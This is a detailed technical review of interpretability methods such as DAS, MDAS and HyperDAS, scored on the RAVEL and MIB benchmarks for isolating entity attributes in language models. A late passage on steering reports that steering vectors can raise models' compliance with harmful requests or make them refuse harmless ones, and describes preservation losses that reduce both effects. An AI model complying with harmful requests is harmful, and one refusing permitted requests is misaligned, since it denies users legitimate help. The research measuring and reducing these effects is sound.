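The averages for each entity type show that DAS doesn't have an advantage on every type. Each cell gives the Entity score, then the Context score, and the last column is half of Llama2-7B's accuracy on that type.

| Entity type | PCA | SAE | RLAP | DBM | DAS | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 38.7 / 35.8 | 52.8 / 50.4 | 48.9 / 48.5 | 56.8 / 51.8 | 62.1 / 58.0 | 48.6 |
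| Nobel laureate | 36.0 / 33.2 | 48.2 / 42.0 | 55.8 / 60.1 | 57.8 / 56.0 | 55.5 / 46.5 | 47.2 |
| Verb | 41.3 / 36.9 | 48.1 / 44.8 | 41.9 / 40.0 | 43.4 / 42.0 | 51.8 / 53.9 | 47.6 |
| Physical object | 43.3 / 48.0 | 52.7 / 54.9 | 50.6 / 56.5 | 54.4 / 57.5 | 61.1 / 71.5 | 47.2 |
| Occupation | 38.1 / 41.7 | 41.1 / 42.0 | 46.9 / 49.1 | 48.3 / 41.7 | 51.8 / 56.6 | 48.2 |

DAS leads these five methods on every type except Nobel laureates, where it loses in both settings. In the Entity setting, masked neurons score 57.8 and DAS scores 55.5. This difference comes mainly from the two year attributes. No method could reliably move a year between unseen laureates. The highest Cause score was 2.3 for birth year and 22.7 for award year. PCA reached the award year score, but it also changed most of the other answers.

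When no feature works, a feature that does very little gets a better Disentangle score. For the birth year, the mask's feature had a Cause score of 0.3 and an Iso score of 98.6, which gives a Disentangle score of 49.5. DAS had 2.3 and 72.7, which gives 37.5. Neither method found the birth year, but the mask changed the other attributes less. On those three attributes (country of birth, field and gender), DAS averages 69.6 and the mask 64.5. The mask's higher overall score therefore doesn't mean that neurons are better coordinates for facts about laureates.

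RLAP's win in the Context setting is harder to discount. It scores 60.1, against 56.0 for masked neurons and 46.5 for DAS. The years again account for part of the gap with DAS, whose feature for the birth year had a Cause score of 7.5 and an Iso score of 13.9. But RLAP still leads without them, averaging 70.3 over the other three attributes compared with 63.9 for DAS. The largest difference is on the laureate's field, where RLAP had a Cause score of 67.3 and an Iso score of 77.7. DAS changed the field more often, with a Cause score of 82.3, but its Iso score was 30.2. RLAP therefore isolated the field better, even though DAS trained on swapped vectors and RLAP never ran the model on one during training.

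Averaging also obscures differences between the verb features. In the Entity setting, the DAS feature for the past tense had a Cause score of 92.0 and an Iso score of 11.9, while the one for the definition had 12.0 and 90.3. Their Disentangle scores are almost equal, at 52.0 and 51.2, although the first feature changed nearly everything and the second changed hardly anything. Perhaps the model stores which verb it has read and works out the past tense only when a prompt requires it. The verb's token would then hold no separate past tense to swap, and moving the verb's identity would change all of its forms together.

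### Larger features change more

The number of coordinates in a feature strongly affects its scores. Huang and colleagues compared features containing about 1 to 50 per cent of the available coordinates. Larger features generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores.

Geometry accounts for part of this. Swapping k randomly chosen directions in an n-dimensional space covers, on average, a fraction k/n of the squared distance between the base and source vectors. With n = 4,096, that is 0.8 per cent for 32 directions and 50 per cent for 2,048. DAS trains its directions, so they may not behave like random ones, but a feature with 2,048 directions can contain much more than the target attribute. In single-task training, the researcher checks for side effects only when choosing the feature size, by picking the one with the best Disentangle score on the tuning data.

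DAS mostly did best with the larger feature sizes, but RLAP usually did best with 32 or 128 directions on attributes that a linear classifier could predict well. This may help to explain RLAP's good isolation on the laureates' field and gender. On continent, another of these attributes, RLAP had an Iso score of 89.4 in the Entity setting but a Cause score of only 21.0, compared with 67.3 and 86.4 for DAS. Swapping RLAP's directions usually failed to change Llama2-7B's answer, so the model was probably also using information that the small feature missed, elsewhere in the vector or at other tokens.

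For all five entity types, DAS also has a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score in the Context setting than in the Entity setting. On physical objects, the Cause score rises from 38.1 to 65.4 and the Iso score falls from 84.0 to 77.7. The higher Cause scores make sense because DAS has already trained on the entities in the Context setting. The lower Iso scores show that a feature can transfer a familiar entity's attribute value to a new prompt and still disturb other facts about the entity.

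A high Cause score is easier to reach on attributes with fewer possible answers. DAS scored 47.5 on the texture of unseen objects, where the only answers are "hard" and "soft", so a swap that made the model choose between them at random would do about as well. Continents have six possible answers, so a Cause score of 86.4 there is much stronger evidence that the feature carries the value.

### Attributes that depend on each other

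Perfect isolation may be impossible for some attributes. Suppose a swap changes the country of Paris to Japan. To count as isolated, the feature must leave the continent as Europe, even though no city in Japan is in Europe. If later layers compute the continent from the country, swapping a feature that encoded only the country would also change the continent, which would lower its isolation score. Huang and colleagues call such changes ripple effects. They don't assume that the model allows every pair of attributes to be separated, and treat a failure to separate a pair as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

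The results for single-task DAS fit this concern. Swapping the feature for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone. Swapping the continent feature changed the timezone in 62 per cent of cases. Some of this is hard to avoid because most timezone names begin with the name of a continent or something close to it, as "America/Los_Angeles" does. Country and language were also hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent were easier to separate.

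RLAP and both the single-task and multi-task versions of the mask and DAS had trouble with the same pairs. These methods have different training objectives, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one of them. It could still come from something they share, such as the correlations in the data or the choice of the last token. A low Iso score for the country could therefore mean either that the method included unrelated directions in the feature or that the model derives the other attributes from the country.

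### How far the results reach

All of these scores come from one model, and Huang and colleagues advise running the benchmark on any other model before choosing a method for it. Their test results come from a single run with the best settings and have no error bars, so the 0.2-point gap between the SAE and RLAP in the Entity setting is too small to rank them. The gap of more than 4 points between DAS and masked neurons is more convincing, especially because DAS leads on four of the five entity types in both settings.

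Another limitation is that the search covers only the last token of the name. Huang and colleagues expect the best methods to use the other tokens too. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on a newer model, Llama3-8B, with a method that chooses the token for each swap. They note that the last token does not hold the information for every entity.

The SAE result generalizes the least, because the SAE had only four times as many features as the vector has neurons, and a classifier chose among them. Later SAEs have scored higher on RAVEL. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports an average Disentangle score of 70.6 for an SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2b. That score isn't directly comparable with 48.6, because it comes from a different language model and from the *SAEBench* (2025) version of the test, which selects features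 with a mask trained on swaps.

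## How does training on several attributes at once reduce unwanted changes?

Single-task DAS changed the model's answer about an unseen city's country in 83.8 per cent of swaps, but only 30.1 per cent of the answers about the city's other attributes stayed the same. To limit such side effects, Huang and colleagues trained the multi-task versions, MDAS and MDBM, both to change the target answer and to preserve the others.

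### The multi-task loss

Suppose the target attribute is the continent, the base city is Paris and the source city is Tokyo. The Cause term is the loss of single-task DAS, which is low when the swap makes the model answer with Tokyo's continent:

L_Cause = CE(output for "Paris is in the continent of" after the swap, "Asia")

Each of the other attributes has an Iso term, which is low when the model still gives the answer for Paris after a swap of the same feature. For language, it is

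L_Iso(language) = CE(output for "People in Paris speak" after the swap, "French")

Cities have five attributes besides the continent, so the full loss is

L = L_Cause + ⅕ · [L_Iso(country) + L_Iso(language) + L_Iso(latitude) + L_Iso(longitude) + L_Iso(timezone)]

The Cause term has the same weight as the five Iso terms together, just as Cause and Iso count equally in the Disentangle score. But the loss depends on the probability of the right answer, while the score only counts right answers. If a swap makes the model assign nearly all the probability to "Japanese" as the language spoken in Paris, the loss is much larger than if "Japanese" narrowly beats "French", although the score counts each case as one failure.

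### How other attributes get into a feature

A large feature can encode more than the continent. Many different subspaces would make the swap reliably produce "Asia", and the Cause term is nearly the same for all of them, so it doesn't push training to remove information that isn't needed to change the continent.

Correlated attributes make this worse, because the Cause term can then favour a direction that mixes them. In the two-neuron model, attribute A lies along u and attribute B along v. Suppose that A and B always change together in the training pairs, as they do between the base (A = +1, B = +1) and the source (A = −1, B = −1). DAS learns one direction, at an angle φ from u towards v. After the swap, the components of the vector are

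A: −(cos 2φ + sin 2φ)

B: cos 2φ − sin 2φ

| Angle from u | A after the swap | B after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the direction u) | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 22.5° | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| 45° (neuron 1) | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the model becomes more confident in its answer as a component moves away from zero, the Cause term is lowest at 22.5°, where A has flipped and is well past zero but B has dropped to zero. An Iso term for B is low when B stays well above zero, so adding it moves the direction back towards u. With the same cross-entropy for both attributes, the combined loss is lowest at exactly 0°. More varied pairs would also help, but two random cities on different continents will usually differ in language too.

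In a real model, the Iso terms turn the learned directions away from parts of the vector that change the other answers when swapped. The researcher fixes the number of directions in MDAS, so training can't drop one, but it can rotate one until swapping it no longer affects those answers. MDBM can switch a neuron off. Huang and colleagues found that MDBM generally worked better without the sparsity penalty that the single-task mask needed, because the Iso terms already kept the mask small. MDAS reached high Disentangle scores with features that used only about 4 per cent of the vector's dimensions.

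### What isolation costs

Multi-task training raised the mask's Disentangle score by 1.5 points in the Entity setting (unseen entities) and 4.1 points in the Context setting (unseen prompt templates). It raised DAS's score by 3.6 and 8.3 points, respectively. The two methods improved in different ways, as shown by averaging Cause and Iso separately over the five entity types.

| Method | Cause, Entity | Iso, Entity | Cause, Context | Iso, Context |
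|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 57.1 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 51.1 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 48.2 | 83.0 |

MDAS preserves far more of the other attributes than DAS but changes the target less often. MDBM gained mainly on the Cause score. Dropping the sparsity penalty may explain this, since the penalty shrinks a mask whether or not its neurons carry the target. If most neurons carry several attributes, MDBM can't come close to the isolation of MDAS, because it can only include or exclude whole neurons.

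On unseen cities, MDAS raised the average Iso score from 51.3 with single-task DAS to 89.8, but lowered the Cause score from 73.0 to 57.1.

| Attribute changed | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 (−17.2) | 92.1 (+24.8) |
| Country | 65.6 (−18.2) | 82.7 (+52.6) |
| Language | 51.7 (−22.3) | 86.4 (+50.1) |
| Latitude | 47.6 (−15.6) | 91.4 (+38.7) |
| Longitude | 46.0 (−10.6) | 93.1 (+42.8) |
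| Timezone | 62.4 (−11.6) | 92.9 (+21.9) |

This trade-off is good for most purposes. The lower Cause scores suggest that single-task DAS produced some of its correct changes by moving much of the city's identity from one prompt to the other. MDAS can't do that without raising its Iso loss.

Nobel laureates account for more than half of the gain in the Context setting, where their Disentangle score rose from 46.5 to 69.2. For the country of birth, the Iso score rose from 37.1 to 86.6 and the Cause score stayed at 72.8. For the laureate's field, Iso rose from 30.2 to 90.2 and Cause fell from 82.3 to 72.0. RLAP, the adversarial probe, scored 60.1 on laureates in this setting, higher than single-task DAS. MDAS beats RLAP on both Cause and Iso for the field, so the weakness of DAS there came from its loss, not from its use of rotated directions.

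### Verbs, objects and the equal-weight average

On unseen verbs, MDAS had an Iso score of 90.2 but a Cause score of only 8.8. Its Disentangle score of 49.5 was lower than the 51.8 of single-task DAS. The problem was clearest for the past tense, which neither method isolated. The DAS feature changed nearly everything, whereas the MDAS feature had an Iso score of 88.4 but changed the past tense in only 1.2 per cent of swaps. Pronunciation was an exception, as MDAS raised its Cause score from 19.5 to 25.0 with almost no change in Iso.

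DAS and MDAS score almost the same on unseen physical objects, at 61.1 and 60.9. DAS already had an Iso score of 84.0 there, which left little to improve. MDAS raised the Iso score by 4.0 points but lowered the Cause score by 4.2.

Weighting Cause and Iso equally favours features with little causal effect, such as most of those that MDAS found for unseen verbs. The harmonic mean penalises such features. When it is calculated for each of the 23 attributes and averaged over entity types, DAS scores about 45 and MDAS about 42 in the Entity setting, which reverses their order. In the Context setting, MDAS still leads by about 58 to 51. Huang and colleagues tuned both methods for the ordinary average, so a different tuning target might change these numbers. Even so, the advantage of MDAS is much more secure on familiar entities than on unseen ones, where cities provide most of the gain.

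### Attributes that stay entangled

Multi-task training largely stopped the features for other city attributes from changing the continent and timezone. It was less successful at separating country from language and latitude from longitude, pairs that the other supervised methods also struggled with.

The average Iso score can hide such a failure. The latitude feature's score of 91.4 averages over five other attributes. If four of them stayed the same in every swap, the longitude could still have changed in 43 per cent of cases.

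Any combination of latitude and longitude describes a real place, so it isn't obvious why the two are so hard to separate. The model may encode a city's position in some mixed form and work out the two numbers later. Country and continent present a different problem, because changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its continent, or its continent to Asia without changing its country, describes an impossible city.

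The test can still make sense as a way to study how the model stores facts. The vector at "Paris" might contain separate entries for "France" and "Europe", and a prompt about the continent might use only the entry for "Europe". RAVEL also tests the country and the continent in separate runs, so the model never has to continue a text that places Paris in both Japan and Europe. Changing MDAS's country feature has only a small effect on the continent, which suggests that Llama2-7B stores the two at least partly separately.

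The same demand is more questionable as a training target. If later layers instead work out the continent from the country, the Iso term penalises an accurate country feature. Training could then favour another direction that changes the country's name in the output but not the continent, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. A benchmark could avoid this by accepting "Asia" as the right continent after a swap that moves Paris to Japan. Huang and colleagues note that MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two benchmarks for editing a model's facts, consider such entailments, whereas RAVEL focuses on separation.

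### Separation across layers

Huang and colleagues also tracked MDAS's country feature across the layers of Llama2-7B. In the early layers, the feature didn't work on unseen cities, so its Cause score was low. The Cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onwards. The Iso score was only about 50 at layer 8, but it rose to about 80 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked.

One possible explanation is that the vector at layer 8 mostly identifies the city, and the next layers add its attributes one by one. Swapping the country at layer 8 would then change the city itself, so every fact that later layers retrieve would also change. By layer 16, the country would have its own directions.

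Results on other models also point to the middle layers. Mueller and colleagues included a version of RAVEL in MIB that requires changing a city's country while preserving its continent and language. On Gemma-2 2B, swapping the whole vector failed to separate these attributes, while DAS found a meaningful signal in the middle layers. On Llama3-8B, Sun and colleagues found the best separation of city attributes around layer 15. Cities may not be typical, though, since Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities but layer 7 for the other four entity types.

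### Learning where to intervene

MDAS learns which directions to swap, but the researcher still chooses the token. In HyperDAS, Sun and colleagues train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose both. It works in four steps:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the hidden vectors from the base and source runs.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. It can also leave a base token unchanged.
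3. It converts the description into a vector v and uses v to reflect a fixed set of 128 orthogonal directions. The reflection is I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), which keeps the directions orthogonal.
4. It swaps the reflected directions between the chosen tokens.

The loss has the same two objectives as the MDAS loss. If the base prompt is about the target attribute, the expected answer is the one for the source entity, and otherwise it is the one for the base entity. An additional loss penalizes the hypernetwork for matching one source token with several base tokens, because the final test allows only one-to-one matches.

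Sun and colleagues compared HyperDAS with MDAS on Llama3-8B, using the best layer between 10 and 15. MDAS always intervened on the last token of the entity's name.

| Entity type | MDAS, Cause | MDAS, Iso | HyperDAS, Cause | HyperDAS, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
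| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

HyperDAS has an average Disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for MDAS. On cities and verbs, it improves both Cause, which measures the intended change, and Iso, which measures whether other attributes stay the same. Choosing better locations can therefore reduce side effects without weakening the intended change. On laureates, HyperDAS leads by only half a point.

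The verb results also show that the multi-task loss alone doesn't explain why MDAS failed on Llama2-7B. Sun and colleagues tested MDAS on Llama3-8B with only the past tense and the singular, using new prompts and mostly familiar verbs, and its Cause score over the two attributes was 74.3. The closest comparison on Llama2-7B is the Context setting, where MDAS changed the past tense in 17.3 per cent of swaps and the singular in 24.3 per cent. The difference could come from the model, the layer or the training data, but two forms of the same verb can evidently be largely separated.

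HyperDAS is flexible enough to satisfy the Iso objective without finding a separate feature. Its hypernetwork originally had access to the attribute named in the base prompt. When that attribute differed from the target, the hypernetwork learned to make no swap, which trivially preserved the answer. Sun and colleagues removed this shortcut by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

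For three-token city names, the best-scoring version took the attribute from the last token of the source name in at least 95 per cent of cases but wrote it into the second-last token of the base name. This is odd because, if a token stores the country, one would expect to read and write the country in the same place. Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric version, which favoured the last token for both reading and writing. Its average score was 76.9, so most of the gain over MDAS disappeared.

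Some other variants show that the Disentangle score, the average of Cause and Iso, can mean little on its own. A symmetric version trained on all entity types together scored 54.8 despite an average Cause score of only 12.0. On cities, a version that swapped whole vectors instead of selected directions scored 49.1, with a Cause score of 0.8 and an Iso score of 97.4. It had no way to separate the attributes, so it apparently learned to change almost nothing.

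HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one pass through the training data on which country a city is in. But it uses less memory than MDAS when there are many attributes, because one hypernetwork serves all of them. For RAVEL's 23 attributes, Sun and colleagues estimate 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for MDAS.

### Using the model's own answers as the target

The Iso term of MDAS rewards the correct answer, whatever probability the model originally gave it. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, instead train a feature to reproduce the model's own probabilities over a list of possible answers. These probabilities come from the source run if the base prompt is about the target attribute, and from the unmodified base run otherwise. The feature therefore has to preserve the model's uncertainty as well as its most likely answer, and training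 needs no list of correct answers.

In Muratore and Mathis's tests on RAVEL, this method trailed DAS for every model and attribute, but it beat the other published methods in all but one comparison. They say it trailed DAS because the model spreads its probability thinly over the many possible values of an attribute.

### Preservation terms in steering

Steering has a similar problem with side effects. It usually adds a vector to the model's activations while the model writes, and a vector that strengthens one behaviour can weaken another. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, steered Qwen2.5-7B to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction or shutdown. This also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent. To prevent this, they trained a new vector v with two terms:

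L(v) = ‖z_v − z_original‖² on prompts for the wanted behaviour + λ‖z_v − z_unsteered‖² on harmful prompts

Here z is the hidden vector at a later layer. The aim is to train a new steering vector that has the same wanted effect as the original but leaves the response to harmful prompts as it was in the unsteered model. Aravindan and colleagues trained on 32 harmless and 32 harmful prompts. They report that the new vector kept the gain in corrigibility, and that the model complied with harmful prompts less often than it did without steering.

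The trade-off appeared again when Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen towards refusal. The original refusal vector reduced harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also reduced full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. The new vector raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3 per cent, but harmful compliance was 27.5 per cent, so most of the intended effect was lost, much as MDAS lost part of its Cause score. They also warn that the method may fail on behaviours that are hard to separate in meaning. For example, when steering a model to write in another language, matching its unsteered refusals may pull the output back towards English.

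In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the preservation term to train part of the model instead of the steering vector. They replace one MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the layer's output from its input. They train the transcoder with three equally weighted losses to strengthen the wanted behaviour under steering, preserve the model's responses to harmful requests under the same steering, and reproduce the original outputs without steering. Researchers can then fit an ordinary steering vector to the modified model.

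For a vector trained only to increase corrigibility in Gemma-3-12B, the replacement reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 35.0 to 12.9 per cent on datasets that Yu and colleagues had kept out of training. It also raised the corrigibility score from 82.0 to 84.1 with steering and from 73.2 to 78.2 without it, so steering added 8.9 points to the original model's score and 5.9 to the modified model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of vector lowered the original model's score by 2.6 points but raised the modified model's by 5.5, so better preservation doesn't always weaken steering.

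*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adds a third requirement. Its method removes directions from an existing steering vector to restore refusals of harmful requests. It also keeps the steering effect close to the original and penalises new refusals of harmless requests. Without this penalty, a model could score well on safety by refusing more requests of every kind.

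Adding steering vectors for several behaviours together often causes interference, according to *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025). That paper's method instead trains one classifier on all the behaviours and steers with the classifier's gradients. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) keeps a separate vector for each behaviour but learns how strongly to apply it at each token, using a training objective that discourages conflicts between vectors.

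Other methods limit side effects by restricting changes in the activations, whereas the Iso term measures changes in the answers. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes how closely the new activation must align with the target direction, then minimises the expected squared change along other meaningful directions. *AlphaSteer* (2025) constrains its steering so that the activations on harmless prompts stay nearly unchanged.

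AlphaSteer's constraint depends on harmless and harmful prompts producing different activations, but on RAVEL, the prompts to change and the prompts to preserve can share the same vector. A token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the vector at "Paris" is identical in "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is in the country of". A method that intervenes there changes the vector in both prompts, so it has to find a change that affects how later layers compute the continent but not the country.

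## Do the rankings hold for other tasks and newer models?

RAVEL tests only facts about entities, and Huang and colleagues ran it on a single model, Llama2-7B. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes a subset of RAVEL and adds multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something. Mueller and colleagues used it to test the methods on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. The first three came out in 2024, after Llama2-7B, but all four are small by today's standards.

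In MIB's causal variable track, DAS has the highest average over layers in 17 of the 18 comparisons scored by accuracy. When each method is scored at its best layer instead, DAS comes first in 11, ties in 2 and loses in 5. MIB's separate circuit track compares ways of finding the components and connections that a model relies on for a task.

### From a hypothesised algorithm to a score

To score a method, Mueller and colleagues write down an algorithm that the language model might be using, with a named variable for each intermediate result. For two-digit addition, the algorithm is the one that children learn at school:

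carry = 1 if the two last digits add up to more than 9, otherwise 0

last digit of the answer = last digit of that sum

leading digits of the answer = first tens digit + second tens digit + carry

The table works through the swap for the base "17+25=" and the source "30+47=".

| Calculation | Carry | Leading digits | Last digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17+25 | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2 | 42 |
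| 30+47 | 0 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 7 | 77 |
| 17+25 with the carry from 30+47 | 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 32 |

The experimenter then makes the matching swap inside the language model. If the model still answers 42, the swapped feature had no effect. If it answers 77, the feature probably contained the whole answer. Only 32 counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

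Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs in which the model gets either input wrong without a swap. They also score one variable at a time, so a good result for the carry doesn't confirm the rest of the algorithm.

For most tasks, they fit each method separately at every layer and at a few hand-picked tokens, and keep the score from the best token at each layer. They report the average of these scores over all layers and the score at the best layer. A high best-layer score means the method can isolate the variable somewhere in the model. A high average means it can do so at many layers, but the average also includes layers where the model may not have computed the variable yet. The tables below show the average first, with the best-layer score in brackets.

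### When swapping everything is enough

In MIB's simplest multiple-choice task (MCQA), the prompt contains the answer. One prompt contains the statement that salmon meat is pink, the question of what colour it is, and the options A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. The ARC (Easy) questions have the same format but require grade-school science. For both tasks, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right option (the order variable, 4 in the salmon example) and then looks up the letter at that position (the answer variable, D in the same example).

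Mueller and colleagues test both variables with three kinds of source prompt. These change the position of the right option, the letters, or both.

| Change in the source | Source's own answer | Expected output after swapping the order | Expected output after swapping the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| Letters become E, Z, F, L | L | D | L |
| Both | F | C | F |

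In the last row, pink is the third option and its letter is F. Copying the order into the base prompt should make the model pick the third letter there, which is C. Copying the answer should make it output F.

The expected output for the answer variable is always the source's own answer. The vector at the last token of the last layer determines the model's next output, so replacing all of it always makes the model give the source's answer. Mueller and colleagues point out that success at this location follows from logic alone. Swapping the whole vector can therefore score 100 without separating the answer from anything else, because these pairs don't require anything else to stay the same.

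The order variable is a harder test. A swap that copies the source's final answer gets only the first row right, and a swap that changes nothing gets only the second row right, so either would score about 33. To score higher, a method has to move the position without moving the letter.

Barez and colleagues recommend a specificity test alongside the interchange test, to measure whether a swap also affects behaviours it shouldn't. The pairs for the order variable include a similar check, since the swap has to preserve the letters of the base prompt, but the pairs for the answer variable don't.

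### Results on multiple choice

| Task and model | Variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked PCA | Masked SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Gemma-2 | Answer | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC, Gemma-2 | Order | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC, Llama-3.1 | Answer | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC, Llama-3.1 | Order | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
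| MCQA, Gemma-2 | Answer | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | Order | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | Answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | Order | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Answer | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | Not reported | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Order | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | Not reported | 49 (99) |

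DAS has the highest average in every row. At the best layer, other methods beat it only on the answer variable, where swapping the whole vector is enough. On ARC in Gemma-2, for example, DAS scores 94 at its best layer, against 99 for masked neurons and 100 for the whole vector. DAS is at a disadvantage because Mueller and colleagues gave it only half as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, while a mask can include nearly every neuron and come close to a complete swap. Its lower score is therefore weak evidence against using DAS to locate the answer.

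The averages for the answer variable need caution too. On MCQA in Gemma-2, DAS averages 95 across layers and scores 97 at its best layer, so it works almost equally well at every layer. One of the two tokens that Mueller and colleagues tried is the letter of the correct option. In the earliest layers, the vector at that token probably encodes little more than the letter itself, so swapping "D" for "F" has much the same effect as editing the prompt. A high score in those layers therefore doesn't show that the model has already worked out the answer.

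The order variable gives a better comparison. DAS used only 16 directions for it, yet on MCQA in Llama-3.1 it scored 91 at its best layer, compared with 74 for the best alternative. On ARC in the same model, the scores were 84 and 83, so the benefit of a learned rotation varies between tasks even when the hypothesised variable is the same.

Qwen-2.5 is an exception. At the best layer, swapping the whole vector transferred the order in 99 per cent of cases, and masked neurons and principal components did about as well as DAS. The tested token at that layer apparently holds the position of the right option but not yet its letter, so the swap doesn't need to leave any other information intact.

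Small differences on MCQA mean little because the public test set has only 50 questions. Even with three source prompts per question, there are at most 150 pairs, so a one-point difference amounts to one or two pairs. ARC has 1,188 test questions, so its results are more precise.

### City facts again

MIB's subset of RAVEL covers the continent, country and language of cities. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. Mueller and colleagues use base prompts that ask for the attribute under test half the time, when the intervention should change the answer, and for another attribute the other half, when it should not.

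This balance makes the accuracy similar to the Disentangle score in the original RAVEL. An intervention that does nothing would score about 50, or somewhat more if the two cities often share the same value. Swapping everything should also score around 50 at best in most layers, because it changes the attributes that are supposed to stay the same.

| Attribute and model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked PCA | Masked SAE | Whole vector |
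|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

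DAS leads in all six rows on both measures, beating masked neurons by 4 to 9 points on average and by 2 to 14 points at the best layer. This agrees with the original RAVEL, where single-task DAS beat masked neurons by about 5 points on unseen cities in Llama2-7B. The ranking on cities therefore holds in two newer models from different companies.

The training differs slightly, though, because MIB trains DAS and the masks on the accuracy itself. If the training pairs have the same balance as the test pairs, both methods also learn from cases where the answer should stay the same, which makes them closer to MDAS and MDBM than to the single-task versions.

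On average, all the trained methods scored lowest on the country attribute. Masked PCA and masked SAE features averaged between 47 and 50 on it, no better than an untouched model would score. Even DAS averaged only 57 in Gemma-2 and 58 in Llama-3.1. This fits the original RAVEL results, where country was hard to separate from language.

The Wikipedia sentences were also harder than the attribute prompts. In Gemma-2, DAS isolated the country well at layers 18 and 19 when the source was an attribute prompt, but generally scored lower when it was a Wikipedia sentence. Mueller and colleagues note that Wikipedia sentences reduce false positives, because they don't prompt an answer that could match the expected one by chance.

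Before any swaps, Gemma-2 answered 70.5 per cent of these city prompts correctly and Llama-3.1 answered 66.5 per cent. Mueller and colleagues removed the prompts that the models got wrong, so the benchmark scores cover only cities that the models know.

### Addition, where no method clearly succeeds

| Model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked PCA | Masked SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
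| Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Gemma-2 is the only case in which DAS does not have the highest average. DAS scores 35 at its best layer, the same as swapping the whole vector, while masked neurons reach 43. But Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma-2 results to be at chance, so the higher neuron score is not meaningful. The Llama-3.1 scores look better, and DAS leads with 54 on average and 65 at the best layer.

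The choice of source prompts explains much of that success. Half of the sources are random sums such as 30+47. The other half have the same tens digits as the base but a different carry. For example, the base might be 27+64=91 and the source 21+60=81. Replacing the base's carry with 0 gives 2+6=8 as the leading digit and leaves 1 as the last, so the expected output is also 81. Copying the source's whole answer, or only its tens digit, would therefore pass the test.

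These pairs let us estimate how simple failures would score. Two random sums have different carries about half the time, so a swap that changes nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the carry-only pairs, scoring about 25 overall. A swap that copies the final answer would be right on nearly all of the carry-only pairs and almost none of the random ones, scoring about 50 overall. All the Gemma-2 scores lie between these two scores.

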